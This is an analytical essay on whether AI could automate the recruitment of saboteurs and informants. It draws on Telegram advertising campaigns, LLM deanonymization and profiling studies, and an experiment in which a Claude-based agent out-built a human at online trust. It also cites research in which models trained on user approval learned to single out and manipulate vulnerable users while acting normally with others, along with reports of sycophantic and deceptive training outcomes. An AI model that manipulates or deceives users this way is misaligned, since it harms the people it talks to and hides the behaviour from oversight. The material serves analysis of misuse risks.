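SCSP gives two reasons for keeping people involved, and neither applies easily to sabotage. One is that software cannot build the trust needed to persuade someone to betray their country, but a man willing to burn a van for money can be recruited without that kind of trust. SCSP's paper also describes software building "rapport and trust" through long, personal conversations, so it is hard to tell how firmly SCSP believes that software cannot build the trust needed for betrayal.

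The other reason is accountability. American agencies answer to Congress and the courts, and SCSP says they owe their sources a duty of care. A service that hires strangers for arson and then fails to pay them is unlikely to care about either. It might still keep human checkpoints out of self-interest, to keep software from ordering an attack its government would regret.

Thomas Mulligan, a RAND researcher and former CIA case officer, is more sceptical. In *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), he expects AI to make case officers more persuasive. An officer could give a model the known facts about a source and get advice on which arguments to use, which topics to avoid and how to dress. He also suggests that AI could handle first contact with "walk-ins", people who turn up offering secrets, because most of them are useless and some are dangerous.

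But Mulligan does not think human spies are becoming obsolete. The Cipher Brief's *Why Human Intelligence Matters More in an AI World* makes the same case more briefly, in response to the columnist David Ignatius's prediction that human spies in the field "will become rare". Mulligan argues that AI will make satellite images, intercepts and data analysis cheap for everyone, so they will give no one much of an advantage, and secrets that only a human source can supply will be worth more. He also expects AI to fill electronic channels with convincing fakes, which will make a meeting in person easier to trust than a message. In an interview for Defense One's *AI may revive old-school tradecraft even as it transforms intelligence work*, he said that human intelligence would need "a real, essential human element" for the foreseeable future.

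Much of this is a defence of human sources rather than human recruiters. If sources become more valuable, a service has more reason to use software to find them. The point about fakes does apply to recruiters, and it might also apply to disposable recruits. As people learn to expect scams, fewer may believe a stranger on Telegram who promises them money.

Mulligan leaves covert action, the category that includes sabotage, out of his article, and says only that AI's consequences there are "profound". He comes close to the subject in a footnote, where he imagines a counterintelligence system that advertises for people nearby to take a photograph or inspect a piece of rubbish for a small fee, without anyone needing to trust a case officer.

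Kyle Cunliffe, an intelligence scholar at the University of Salford, is doubtful about online recruitment of any kind in the places where spying is hardest. His *Cyber-enabled tradecraft and contemporary espionage* (2023) describes a "tradecraft paradox" that faces Western services trying to recruit senior officials in Moscow or Beijing. Contacting such an official is so risky that an officer needs good reason to trust them first, but the officer has no safe way to develop that trust without contact. Going online does not solve the problem, because security services can read the messages, or take over the candidate's account and reply in their place. A language model would not solve it either, because writing more fluent messages does not make them harder to intercept.

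The paradox mostly does not apply to disposable recruits in Europe, because the police cannot reach the recruiter and he has no valuable source to protect. If he writes to an undercover officer by mistake, he may lose only an evening's work. Cunliffe himself expects online methods to work better outside Russia and China.

His warning about stored messages does apply to automated recruitment. He cites a report in Chinese state media about a low-level source who communicated with his foreign recruiter through a chat app. Once investigators had focused on the case, they used the recruiter's old chat logs to find around forty other suspected spies. A single system that ran thousands of conversations would hold records of them all, so one breach could expose far more people than the arrest of one busy handler.

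The closest parallel to mass recruitment of saboteurs comes from research on extremism. *When AI Agents Recruit*, a 2026 article by Kenneth Yeo Yaoren of RSIS, a Singapore university institute, warns of "agentic proselytisers", AI agents that would find vulnerable people, befriend them and draw them into extremist communities. Human recruiters have done this well but slowly. Yeo's example is Muhammad Wanndy Mohamed Jedi, a Malaysian member of Islamic State who built a following on Facebook and Telegram through personal appeal and a reputation for religious authority. Yeo found no evidence that any organised group was yet using chatbots to radicalise people.

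He thinks models are already persuasive enough, and that the remaining difficulty is making credible first contact, which requires convincing social media accounts. He would therefore ban AI agents from contacting people unprompted. That might hinder an extremist recruiter who seeks out lonely teenagers, but it would not have affected Privet Bot, which advertised and waited for candidates to write first. A recruiter of saboteurs can also often just offer money, without having to change what someone believes as an extremist recruiter does.

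So the experts' doubts about trust matter little for someone who will do one job for money and never hear from the service again. They matter more for recruits the service wants to use again, who need a reason to come back, and most for intermediaries such as Baburov in the parcel case, who relied on old friendships.

### Two calculations with invented numbers

Simple arithmetic can show where automation would help, even without real data. All the starting figures in the next two examples are invented.

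Suppose a recruiter contacts 10,000 people. Five percent reply, 20 percent of those keep talking, 10 percent of those agree to do something, and half of those actually do it:

10,000 × 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 5

The 10,000 contacts produce 500 replies, 100 continuing conversations, ten agreements and five acts. Because the rates multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the acts to ten, as long as the others stay the same. With 100,000 contacts and unchanged rates, the recruiter would get 50 acts, more than the 41 real incidents that ICCT added in its latest update.

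The rates may not stay the same, however. Suppose a friendly AI agent doubles the share of people who keep talking from 20 to 40 percent, so that 200 conversations continue instead of 100. If the extra 100 people enjoy the chat but would never commit a crime, the agreement rate falls from 10 to 5 percent, and there are still only ten agreements and five acts. An experiment that measured only how long people kept talking would overstate the agent's success at recruitment.

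The other example concerns labour. Let *s* be the share of staff hours that goes on conversation, and *r* the fraction of that work that AI removes, after subtracting the time people spend supervising it. Work that used to take one hour now takes 1 − *s* × *r* hours, so output per hour is multiplied by:

1 / (1 − *s* × *r*)

If conversation takes 60 percent of staff time and AI removes 90 percent of that time, it saves 54 percent of the total. The same work then takes 46 percent of the hours, so output per hour rises by a factor of about 2.2. Even if AI removed all of the conversation, the other 40 percent of the work would remain, so output per hour could rise by a factor of at most 2.5. Computer scientists use Amdahl's law to describe this limit on the gain from speeding up only part of a job.

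The result depends heavily on *s*. If the 87 percent from the scam compound were a share of hours, the same AI would multiply output by about 4.6, with a ceiling of 7.7. If conversation took only 30 percent of a recruiter's time, even a perfect conversational AI would multiply output by only about 1.4.

The level of automation also matters. If AI only drafts messages, a person still reads every one, so *r* may be modest. Supervised conversation could raise it much higher. End-to-end automation would remove the ceiling, because software would also take over the rest of the job, including payments, checking and the choice of tasks. A service might therefore gain more from software that handles this dull work reliably than from software that talks more fluently.

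If 2.2 times the output meant 22,000 contacts instead of 10,000, and the rates stayed the same, the recruiter would get 11 acts instead of five.

Both gains vanish if something else limits recruitment. Suppose only 20 people within the recruiter's reach would agree, and the recruiter found ten of them in the first 10,000 contacts. However many more messages the software sends, it can find only the other ten. If half of the 20 act, the total stops at ten acts.

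Recruiters are more likely to run short of willing people when the task is openly criminal. On RentAHuman, the 303 job posts attracted nearly 51,000 applications, and Mehta and Deshkumar found that few of the available places had been taken. Plenty of people were willing to run an errand for a stranger, so a recruiter who can disguise sabotage as an errand would gain more from automation than one who asks for arson.

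Arrests and exposure can also limit recruitment. If one contact in 10,000 is an undercover officer or a journalist, a recruiter who writes to 100,000 people should expect to meet ten of them. Each meeting may do him little harm by itself, but exposure can also cut him off from other potential recruits. When the reporters behind the fictional Ivanov sent Telegram their findings, the company blocked Grey Zone, the channel that had advertised Privet Bot, for many users in the EU. Faster replies don't help a recruiter whose advertisements no longer reach anyone. If police catch saboteurs as quickly as the service can hire them, hiring more may mostly lead to more arrests.

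The labour formula can also understate the gain, because it assumes that an organisation already has competent recruiters and that AI makes them faster. SCSP quotes a Microsoft analyst who thinks Chinese operatives use AI tools to make up for their lack of experience overseas. If an intelligence service or small group has nobody who could hold the conversation, the formula has no earlier output to multiply, and even a mediocre AI recruiter would be a new capability.

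## Spotting and assessing candidates

The recruitment cycle begins with spotting possible recruits and assessing each one's access, motive, reliability and honesty, including whether he is who he claims to be. People who hire disposable recruits have found a way to do very little of either, though both stages look easy to automate because they involve a lot of reading and software can read far more than any case officer.

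### Searching and advertising

A service can search for individuals, as the officer at the trade fair does, or advertise and let candidates come forward. Searching suits work that only a few people could do, as when Chinese services approach officials through fake consultancies, while advertising suits work that almost anyone could do, such as burning a car.

Two methods fall between waiting for volunteers and searching for candidates, and neither needs a language model. Zoria (2026), in *Russia is stepping up fake Ukrainian government pages as bait*, reports a warning from Ukraine's SSU that Russian intelligence runs fake government pages and collects data on their subscribers. The subscribers have come forward, but not for sabotage, so someone still has to sift through them. Ukrainian police say that Russian handlers also recruit through dating apps, according to Struck-Feshchenko (2026),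 in *Six Murder Plots, Teen Recruits, Dating Apps*.

Finding people to contact can also be very cheap. Private firms that recruit soldiers for the Russian army use targeted Telegram advertisements and buy phone numbers for as little as 12 cents each, according to Meduza's *iStories investigation shows how Russia recruits soldiers for its war against Ukraine* (2026). The comparison is loose because army recruitment is legal in Russia, while sabotage is illegal in Europe. Still, any AI search tool has to compete with prices like these.

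### Twenty million job advertisements

In July 2026 Vot Tak, a Russian-language news outlet based in Poland, published an investigation into recruitment through Telegram job chats. LRT English's *Filming drones, burning jeeps in Lithuania. Behind Russia's sabotage network* (2026), a shortened version of the investigation, reports more than 20 million advertisements since the start of the year. Nearly 12.6 million were in Russian-language chats and more than 8.8 million in Ukrainian-language ones. On 12 May alone, around 10,000 almost identical posts promised "simple technical work" and gave the same contact, an account called Jan Pol. Anyone who wrote to Jan Pol learned at once that the work was illegal and received a price list for arson.

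The recruiters posted the advertisements through intermediary accounts, many of which existed for only a few days. More than 80 percent of the accounts that Vot Tak identified had phone numbers from India, Iran or Arab countries. Copying one text into thousands of chats takes a simple script and a supply of accounts. The Insider's *"Job portal" in Poland is used by pro-Russian forces to recruit saboteurs* reports that a paid bot did the posting in some Polish chats that Vot Tak had examined earlier. The recruiters also offered recruits $100 for each new saboteur they brought in, which gives the job of spotting candidates to people who may already know someone willing.

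The total of 20 million counts posts, so it is weak evidence of how many people read the advertisements. One text copied into a thousand chats counts as a thousand posts. Because the advertisements hide their purpose, anyone counting them also has to separate them from ordinary scams with similar wording.

There are far fewer attacks than advertisements. The SSU said during 2026 that it had recorded over 300 acts of sabotage and terrorism by Russia that year. Even if the advertisements had led to all 300, that would be one act for roughly every 67,000 posts. But some people clearly do respond. The Insider's *Telegram recruiters seek saboteurs in EU countries, offering $3,000 for arson attacks* summarises Vot Tak's review of Ukrainian court verdicts from 2026, which found 47 convictions for sabotage or terrorism. Court documents in 33 of those cases mentioned recruitment through Telegram.

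On 23 November 2026 Ukraine's military intelligence agency, HUR, made a very similar claim about Discord, a chat app popular with gamers. It said that Russian services had used more than 20 million disguised job listings there since the start of the year. UNITED24 Media's *Russia's Discord Recruitment Drive* and 24 Канал's *Россия вербует агентов в Европе через Discord* (2026) both cite a post on HUR's Telegram channel for the claim. Neither article explains how HUR counted the listings.

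HUR and Vot Tak both describe 20 million posts since January and throwaway accounts with Indian and Iranian phone numbers. HUR gives the pay as $1,500 to $3,000, the same range that Lrytas' *Perspėja* (2026) had taken from Vot Tak's investigation in July. Telegram requires a phone number to open an account and Discord generally does not, so the detail about the numbers fits Telegram better. It seems more likely that somebody attached the Telegram count to the wrong app than that HUR found a second campaign of the same size. HUR's figure is poor evidence about Discord unless HUR explains its source.

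When the job is burning a car, AI search can add little to advertising on this scale. A man who replies has shown that he wants money and will write to a stranger about vaguely described work. If he keeps writing after seeing the price list, the recruiter has learned more about him than his old posts would have revealed. Search could add more when the job requires particular access, because someone who works in a railway control room may never look at a job chat.

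AI might help more with the replies. The recruiter behind Jan Pol told Vot Tak's reporter that he spent 18 hours a day answering people, received 100 to 150 messages a day and earned $15,000 a month. He was talking to someone he hoped to recruit, so he may have exaggerated, but his complaint is some of the only public evidence that recruitment is limited by how much time operators have. Even 150 messages over 18 hours is only about one every seven minutes, though, and he also had existing recruits to manage. A language model could shorten his day considerably if he spent most of it answering newcomers.

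### Profiling people from their posts

Language models can infer personal details from what people write online. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could infer attributes such as location, income and sex from the comments of 520 Reddit users. In about 85 percent of cases, the best model's first guess matched the answer of a human who had studied the profile, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of human labour. Some of the human answers may have been wrong. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reports that AutoProfiler, a 2025 system of four cooperating AI agents, reached 85 to 92 percent accuracy on pseudonymous accounts.

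Lermen and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could identify people from anonymized profiles. They took the profiles of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, then gave each profile to an agent that could search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 people (67 percent), named the wrong person 25 times and gave no answer for most of the rest, so about 90 percent of the names it gave were right. Each search cost between $1 and $4, which is cheap for an investigation but at least eight times the price of one of the army recruiters' phone numbers.

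They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looking for each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. When set so that 99 percent of its answers were right, the system found 45 percent of the accounts, while an older statistical method found 0.1 percent. This direction is closer to traditional spotting, because an officer may know who has access to something and want to know what that person says under another name.

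People who post little are much harder to find. In another test, Lermen and colleagues matched Reddit users across film forums. With 90 percent of its matches correct, the system found 3 percent of users who had mentioned only one film in both places, but 48 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more. The Hacker News users were also unusually easy to find because they had linked to their own LinkedIn pages and were not trying to hide.

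Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, show how much identification depends on which people are chosen. They generated 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit, then asked 15 model configurations to identify those people. The best five named the right person in 47 to 48 percent of cases. Some models did so in 15 to 28 percent of cases without searching the web, from what they had learned in training.

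But when Wen and Li examined 1,250 real, anonymised interviews with professionals, they could verify only 43 identifications, or 3.4 percent. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) found 53 in the same collection. These figures are low partly because matches are hard to check when nobody has published the answers, and Wen and Li also used a small model for this part of their study. The rest of the gap is probably because people differ in what they have put online. Scientists, who publish, were easier to find. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), Li linked six of 24 scientists' interviews to specific published works. Lermen and colleagues identified nine of 33 scientists, though they could not fully confirm the matches.

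Models also make confident-looking mistakes. In Wen and Li's experiments, the correct name sometimes appeared in the search results but the model chose someone else. In about 82 percent of those cases, it named a specific, uninvolved person. However, the models' own confidence ratings helped considerably in filtering out wrong answers. Of the answers that the six strongest configurations rated as high-confidence, between 89 and 97 percent were right.

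None of this matters much to a recruiter like Jan Pol, who can write to a pseudonymous account without knowing whose it is and ask for a name if he wants one. Identification would be more useful for finding someone with rare access or checking a candidate's story against his history.

Phishing research has tested whether automated background checks are good enough to act on. Phishing means tricking someone into clicking a harmful link or revealing a password. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding and colleagues, 2024) divided 101 participants into four groups and sent them phishing emails. For two of the groups, software researched each person online and wrote a personalized email, with some human help for one of them. The research was accurate and comprehensive in 88 percent of cases. *An LLM Agent-based Framework for Whaling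 Countermeasures* (2026) reports that 4 percent of the profiles were inaccurate, so the remaining 8 percent were presumably thin but not wrong.

Recipients clicked the link in 54 percent of the personalized emails, whether fully automated or written by human experts, and in 12 percent of the generic ones. The groups were small, so these percentages are imprecise, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. However, a click takes a second and seems harmless, so the result is better evidence that software can get a stranger's attention than that it can find someone who would commit a crime.

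### Inferring personality and distress

A case officer assessing a candidate also wants to know what sort of person he is. *Large Language Models Can Infer the Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (Peters and Matz, 2024) tested how well GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could rate people on the "Big Five" personality traits, such as conscientiousness and neuroticism, from their Facebook posts. The models' ratings correlated with people's own questionnaire scores at 0.29 on average, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The ratings therefore accounted for about 8 percent of the variation in people's scores (the correlation squared). That is enough to be useful across thousands of people, for example in advertising, but it is a poor basis for judging one person.

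Models infer personality better if they can ask questions. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024), Peters, Cerf and Matz had people chat with a GPT-4 chatbot. The average correlation was 0.44 when the chatbot steered the conversation towards personality, and 0.22 when it aimed for a more natural chat. Current models probably do somewhat better, but they are still limited by what a person reveals.

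Predictions of distress from text are about as rough. Eichstaedt, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Facebook Language Predicts Depression in Medical Records*, studied 683 hospital patients, of whom 114 had a diagnosis of depression. Given one patient with the diagnosis and one without, their software picked the right one 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting Individual-Level Income from Facebook Profiles*, found a correlation of up to 0.43 between predicted and actual income among 2,623 Americans. Income is an imperfect guide to financial distress, since someone who earns well may have large debts.

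Both of those studies used older kinds of machine learning, and a language model would probably improve on them. But even a perfect measure of debt or depression would be a poor guide to who is willing to commit sabotage, because hardly any of the millions of people who are short of money would burn a stranger's car to get it.

### Why an accurate classifier still picks mostly the wrong people

Willing people are hard to find because they are rare, and better software only partly solves this problem. Suppose 100 people in a town of 100,000 would burn a vehicle for money if a stranger asked. A classifier, software that sorts people into groups, reads everyone's posts and flags 90 percent of the willing people and only 5 percent of the others. These numbers are invented, and they make the classifier far more accurate than anything in the personality research.

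The classifier flags 90 of the 100 willing people. It also flags 5 percent of the other 99,900, which is 4,995 people. The share of flagged people who are actually willing is therefore:

90 / (90 + 4,995) = 1.8 percent

Suppose a classifier flags 90 percent of willing people and 5 percent of unwilling ones. If one person in 1,000 is willing, more than 98 percent of the people it flags are unwilling. If 1,000 people answer an advertisement and 100 of them are willing, the same classifier flags 90 willing people and 45 unwilling ones, so two-thirds of its choices are right. The improvement comes from the advertisement, which has already filtered out most of the unwilling people.

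| Group the classifier sorts | Willing people | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Flagged people who are willing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 townspeople | 100 | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| 1,000 people who answered an advertisement | 100 | 90 | 45 | 67% |

A recruiter might still be happy with 1.8 percent, which is about 18 times better than choosing people at random. Messaging the wrong people costs almost no money, but some of them will report it. The SSU runs a Telegram chatbot called "Burn the FSB-man" for such reports, and if 1 percent of the 4,995 used it, the authorities would receive about 50 reports.

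Lermen and colleagues seem to have avoided this problem, but their test was far too small to confirm it. They estimate that if only one in 10,000 of the accounts they investigated had a match, their method could still find at least 9 percent of the matches, with 90 percent of its answers right. By their own formula, that requires no more than about one false match per million accounts that have no match. They tested only about 5,000 such accounts. Even if that test had produced no errors, the true error rate could still be one in 1,700, and then only about 1.5 percent of the answers would be right.

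Identifying a person is easier, in one important way, than judging whether they would commit arson. Identity leaves traces that others can check, such as a series of jobs that only one person has held, while willingness usually leaves no such trace until somebody makes an offer.

### Models that learn who is susceptible

Software might also learn to recognise susceptible people without being told what to look for. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes how Seymour and Tully used machine learning to pick out social media users who were more likely to fall for phishing, and then to write messages based on topics from their timelines. This early version of the idea predates chatbots.

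Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found that a language model could learn something similar by accident. They trained models to earn approval from simulated users in settings such as a therapy chat and a booking service. Even when only 2 percent of the simulated users rewarded manipulative answers, the models learned to recognise those users from the conversation and manipulate them, while behaving normally with everyone else. Tests on typical users would therefore have missed the manipulation.

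The models learned to look for vulnerable people without being asked, because doing so earned more approval. A recruiter might get the same effect by training a model on which conversations ended in agreement, but he would need a great many conversations with known outcomes. Vot Tak's advertisements may well have generated enough chats. But if sabotage is as rare as the SSU's figures suggest, the model would have few successes to learn from and might mostly learn to please people who enjoy chatting.

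The experiment's biggest weakness is that another language model played the users, and the researchers had built in the vulnerability that the trained models found. Real people reveal their vulnerabilities less clearly. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, also used simulated audiences and found that training models to win sales, votes and attention made them more deceptive. They did not test whether the models singled out particular people.

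In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the updated model flattered users excessively. The company later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. This is some evidence from real users that training on approval can go wrong, but it does not show that the model had learned to treat vulnerable users differently.

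### Police officers, journalists and fraudsters

Some people who answer a recruiter do not intend to do the work. They include police officers who want evidence, journalists who want a story and fraudsters who want an advance payment. All three have good reason to display the qualities that a recruiter looks for in a chat.

Recruiters have not been good at spotting undercover journalists. OCCRP's reporters invented a land surveyor, and Vot Tak's posed as residents of several countries and received offers of work in Lithuania, Latvia, Poland and the Czech Republic. One of them chatted with the recruiter behind Jan Pol for days before being offered $1,500 to burn a NATO vehicle. Meduza's *We need eyes and ears* (2025) describes an earlier case, in which a journalist from Novaya Gazeta Europe posed as a recruit for a Telegram operation that asked people in Europe to photograph military bases.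 These cases probably exaggerate the recruiters' carelessness, because reporters who are blocked early have little to publish.

An AI agent could do some of the checking that these recruiters skipped by comparing a candidate's account of himself with public information about him. But many genuine recruits have almost no public history, particularly if they are young or have recently moved country, so a thin record would not show that someone was lying. A detailed record would not prove much either, since OCCRP's reporters had invented one for their surveyor.

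Language models also make false identities easier to build. In the AgentDoxx study, Wen and Li showed 30 people a mix of real interviews and interviews written by a small language model. The judges were right 49.3 percent of the time, no better than chance. A police force could use such a model to keep dozens of invented candidates talking to a recruiter, who would have to work out which candidates were real.

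Automated lie detection is unlikely to help the recruiter much. People are bad at detecting lies: *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from more than 24,000 judges and found an average accuracy of 54 percent. Software can do better in the laboratory. In *Verbal Lie Detection Using Large Language Models*, Loconte, Russo and colleagues (2023) trained a model that reached about 80 percent accuracy on true and false statements about opinions, memories and plans. But when they trained it on two of those subjects and tested it on the third, accuracy fell to near chance, apparently because the model had mostly learned how people lie about particular subjects.

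General-purpose chatbots have a different weakness in that they can mistake honest people for liars. In one interrogation-style test reported in *The (In)Efficacy of AI Personas in Deception Detection Experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025), AI judges correctly identified 86 percent of lies but only 20 percent of truthful statements. A recruiter who relied on such a judge would turn away most genuine candidates.

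Detecting lies would be harder still in real recruitment. In experiments, researchers know who is lying, about half the statements are usually false, and participants have little at stake. An undercover officer has prepared his story, may have told it many times and can take ten minutes over each reply. Nobody has published a field test of automated lie detection on undercover officers, and one would be difficult to run because a recruiter seldom learns which of the candidates who vanished were police.

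The base-rate problem also affects recruiters who screen for undercover officers. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (US National Research Council, 2003) describes a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees that includes ten spies. A polygraph test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also fail almost 1,600 loyal employees. If undercover officers are rare among the people who answer an advertisement, strict screening will likewise reject many more real candidates than impostors.

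Recruiters in the known cases mostly tested candidates by setting a small first task and asking for a video of it. An automated recruiter could do the same, but if one AI system assessed every candidate in the same way, police who found a cover story that worked could use it repeatedly. Human recruiters have different habits and suspicions, so a story that fools one may not fool the next.

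## Developing trust through conversation

Development is the stage after a candidate passes a recruiter's checks, when the recruiter goes from being a stranger to being someone the candidate trusts or depends on. Trust and dependence don't always occur together. A man in debt may depend on a handler's payments while believing little of what the handler tells him, and a lonely man may trust an online friend who has never given him anything. Conversation alone can build trust, but dependence usually requires something more tangible, such as money.

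A recruiter who builds trust by text has to keep his persona consistent, including details such as his home town. He has to remember what the candidate tells him, such as that his mother is due to have an operation, and later ask how it went. He has to reply at believable times and sometimes write first. He also needs to respond to bad news with sympathy and have an answer ready when the candidate asks who he really is.

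Language models can express sympathy well, but they handle timing poorly. An ordinary chatbot replies at once, never starts a conversation and does not account for a night passing between messages. It can also lose track of what someone wrote days ago. Gressel and colleagues had to build software around their models to deal with these problems before they could compare the models with people.

### A week of texting with a person and a model

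Their experiment on romance-baiting scams is the closest published comparison of a model and a person doing this kind of work. The researchers recruited 36 volunteers from the community around an Indian university. Four took part in a pilot and 32 started the main study, but ten of the 32 withdrew, citing the time involved or a lack of interest. The remaining 14 women and eight men came from 12 countries.

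The researchers told the volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online, and asked them to text two people on WhatsApp for a week, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. One was a trained member of the university's staff. The other was an AI agent that wrote its messages with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Both followed a seven-day plan based on real scammers' playbooks, but the chats stayed platonic and excluded voice and video.

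At the end, the volunteers rated each partner on standard questionnaires about trust. The model averaged 3.78 out of 5 and the human 3.31 (Greenberg, 2026, *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans*). The model scored higher on every scale, but the gap was clearer on some than others. In the table, the p-value is the chance of a gap at least that large if people trusted both partners equally. The effect size runs from 0, for no difference, to 1.

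| What the scale measures | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional trust | 0.004 | 0.70 |
| Feeling of connection | 0.020 | 0.54 |
| Reliability | 0.076 | 0.40 |
| Trust in online dealings | 0.085 | 0.39 |
| Overall trust | 0.007 | 0.64 |

The result for behaviour is less certain. Only about ten people (46 percent) installed a harmless app for the model, and about four (18 percent) did so for the human. Gressel and colleagues call this difference significant, but the main text of their paper gives no test for it. Since every volunteer received both requests, the answer depends on how many people agreed to only one. If all four who installed the human's app also installed the model's, then six people agreed only to the model's request and none agreed only to the human's. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 3 percent of the time. If only three of the four installed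 both, the split is seven to one and the probability rises to 7 percent, above the usual cut-off of 5 percent. With so few people, the true rate for the model could be anywhere from about 27 to 65 percent.

The requests also differed. The human suggested a puzzle game, while the model suggested a productivity app that, according to Greenberg, it claimed to have coded. People may be more willing to help a friend test his own work than to download a game he likes. The researchers had a reasonable motive for using different apps, since two identical requests might have made the volunteers suspicious. But some of the gap may be due to the apps.

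The volunteers sent between 70 and 80 percent of their messages to the model, which one of them called "a very good listener". A person with other things to do can't easily match that attention, so the experiment may have measured effort as much as skill. A recruiter choosing between software and staff would not care whether the model's advantage came from effort or skill, but might care that the human partners had only six hours of training, although Greenberg describes them as experts in romance scams.

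An ethics board approved the deception because the risk was no greater than that of ordinary online messaging and no honest version of the study could have answered the question. The researchers screened volunteers for distress, read the chats twice a day and told everyone the truth as soon as the week was over. They recorded no harm, though some volunteers were shocked, including one who said, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real."

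### From installing an app to sabotage

Most of what the model did in the experiment would also be useful to a recruiter of saboteurs. It kept up a false identity for a week, paid attention and recovered from mistakes. When it forgot a volunteer's name or introduced itself a second time, it blamed a bad memory and the volunteer accepted the excuse.

But the model's advantage was clearest on emotional trust, which matters much more in a romance scam than in a paid job. A paid arsonist needs to believe that the recruiter will pay him and is not a police officer, whether or not he feels understood. The reliability scale comes closer to measuring that belief, and the model's advantage on it was smaller and could be due to chance.

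The volunteers also met their partners through a university study, which gave them a reason to trust each other that they would not have with a stranger on Telegram. Because the researchers had asked them for 15 minutes a day, the experiment could not measure how many people would otherwise have stopped replying on the first evening. A man who has answered a job advertisement has money as a reason to continue, but he may lose interest in a recruiter who spends a week asking about his childhood.

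The experiment is more relevant to unwitting couriers. Trying out a friend's app is a small, seemingly harmless favour, like the parcel Kovacs carried for his son's godfather. If a model can earn even a little of that goodwill within a week, a recruiter may not need an old friend to make the request. But driving from Riga to Vilnius takes far more effort than installing an app, and nobody has tested whether a friend of one week could persuade someone to do it.

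### How scam centres divide the work

The evidence of how people use models to build trust is better for fraud than for espionage, because AI companies can see what scammers type into their products. In February 2025 OpenAI (2025) reported banning accounts, apparently in Cambodia, that used its models to translate and write short comments for a romance and investment scam. By 2026 some groups were using models to handle whole parts of the conversation.

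OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes one such group, also probably in Cambodia, which ran a fake dating agency for Indonesian men. Advertisements led to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist and sent the men on to Telegram. There, some replies were automated and others came from staff using ChatGPT. After gaining a man's trust, the "receptionist" handed him over to a "mentor", who used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing him to pay for a series of tasks. The group's own messages suggest it was dealing with hundreds of men at a time, but OpenAI could not verify this. OpenAI also thinks targeted advertising was a main reason the men engaged, so the group's success is only partly evidence of what the chatbot could do.

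Other scammers still used AI mainly as a writing aid. A group posing as lawyers who could recover stolen money most often asked ChatGPT to translate. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a scam centre around Poipet, Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to create personas, write to victims and keep records of its workers' debts and fines. People still had to copy the text, choose what to send and manage the staff.

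Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that a Chinese app studio used Anthropic's model Claude to run AI personas on more than 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 personas exchanged roughly 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people, an average of at most 94 messages per person, or about seven a day. The personas worked autonomously, and some users told them about serious illness or acute distress.

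The studio still paid people to take live video calls and follow users back on social media, which Claude could not do. The apps had about one real person for every three AI personas. Even these workers picked their replies from a list that another model suggested.

This is the strongest evidence so far that software can hold such conversations on a large scale without a person approving each message. But users were paying for the conversation itself, so the studio never had to use their trust to get them to make a difficult decision, which is the stage that scam compounds reserve for senior staff. A recruiter who wants a warehouse burned would have to reach that stage, because months of friendly chat alone would gain them nothing.

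### Whether people can tell

A Turing test measures whether people can tell a machine from a person by exchanging text with both. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), judges had five minutes to decide which was which. When GPT-4.5 was told to play a particular kind of person, judges took it for the human 73 percent of the time. In a 15-minute version with GPT-5, judges identified the machine in only 41 percent of games.

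*A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) reports that later result, but its own experiment had the opposite outcome. The games had no time limit, and in 37 of them only one person mistook the model for the human. The judges usually took longer than five minutes, so extra time may have helped them. But the model was GPT-4-Turbo, from 2023, and its age may explain the result just as well.

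A Finnish experiment suggests that time alone is no longer enough for people to tell a chatbot from a person. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tested ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish, expecting it to do worse than in English because models learn from far less Finnish text. Their 36 judges could ask anything, and games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. The judges did no better than guessing, with 47 percent choosing correctly, 44 percent choosing wrongly and the rest undecided.

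The judges were wrong most often when they relied on language. Many assumed that slang and missing punctuation were signs of a human, but the model could produce both. They did better when they asked about personal experiences or tried to exploit known weaknesses of AI. The result means that speaking a small language no longer gives people much protection from a recruiter working across Europe. A Russian officer with poor Finnish would probably have been detected sooner than the model was.

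Shared experience may be harder to fake. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model could reproduce the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. A model posing as a fellow veteran might have similar trouble convincing someone who had served. It would certainly have had trouble producing the old navy photographs that Baburov sent to Katser.

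The romance-baiting experiment is harder to interpret. During the week, only one of the 22 volunteers concluded unaided that a partner was an AI. But when the researchers revealed that one of the two partners was an AI, 20 of the 22 picked the right one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, in which odd moments that people had explained away look like obvious clues once they know the answer. That is plausible, but the volunteers still had to work out which partner was the AI, so the clues must have been good enough to use. Most volunteers had no reason to look for them before the researchers told them an AI was involved.

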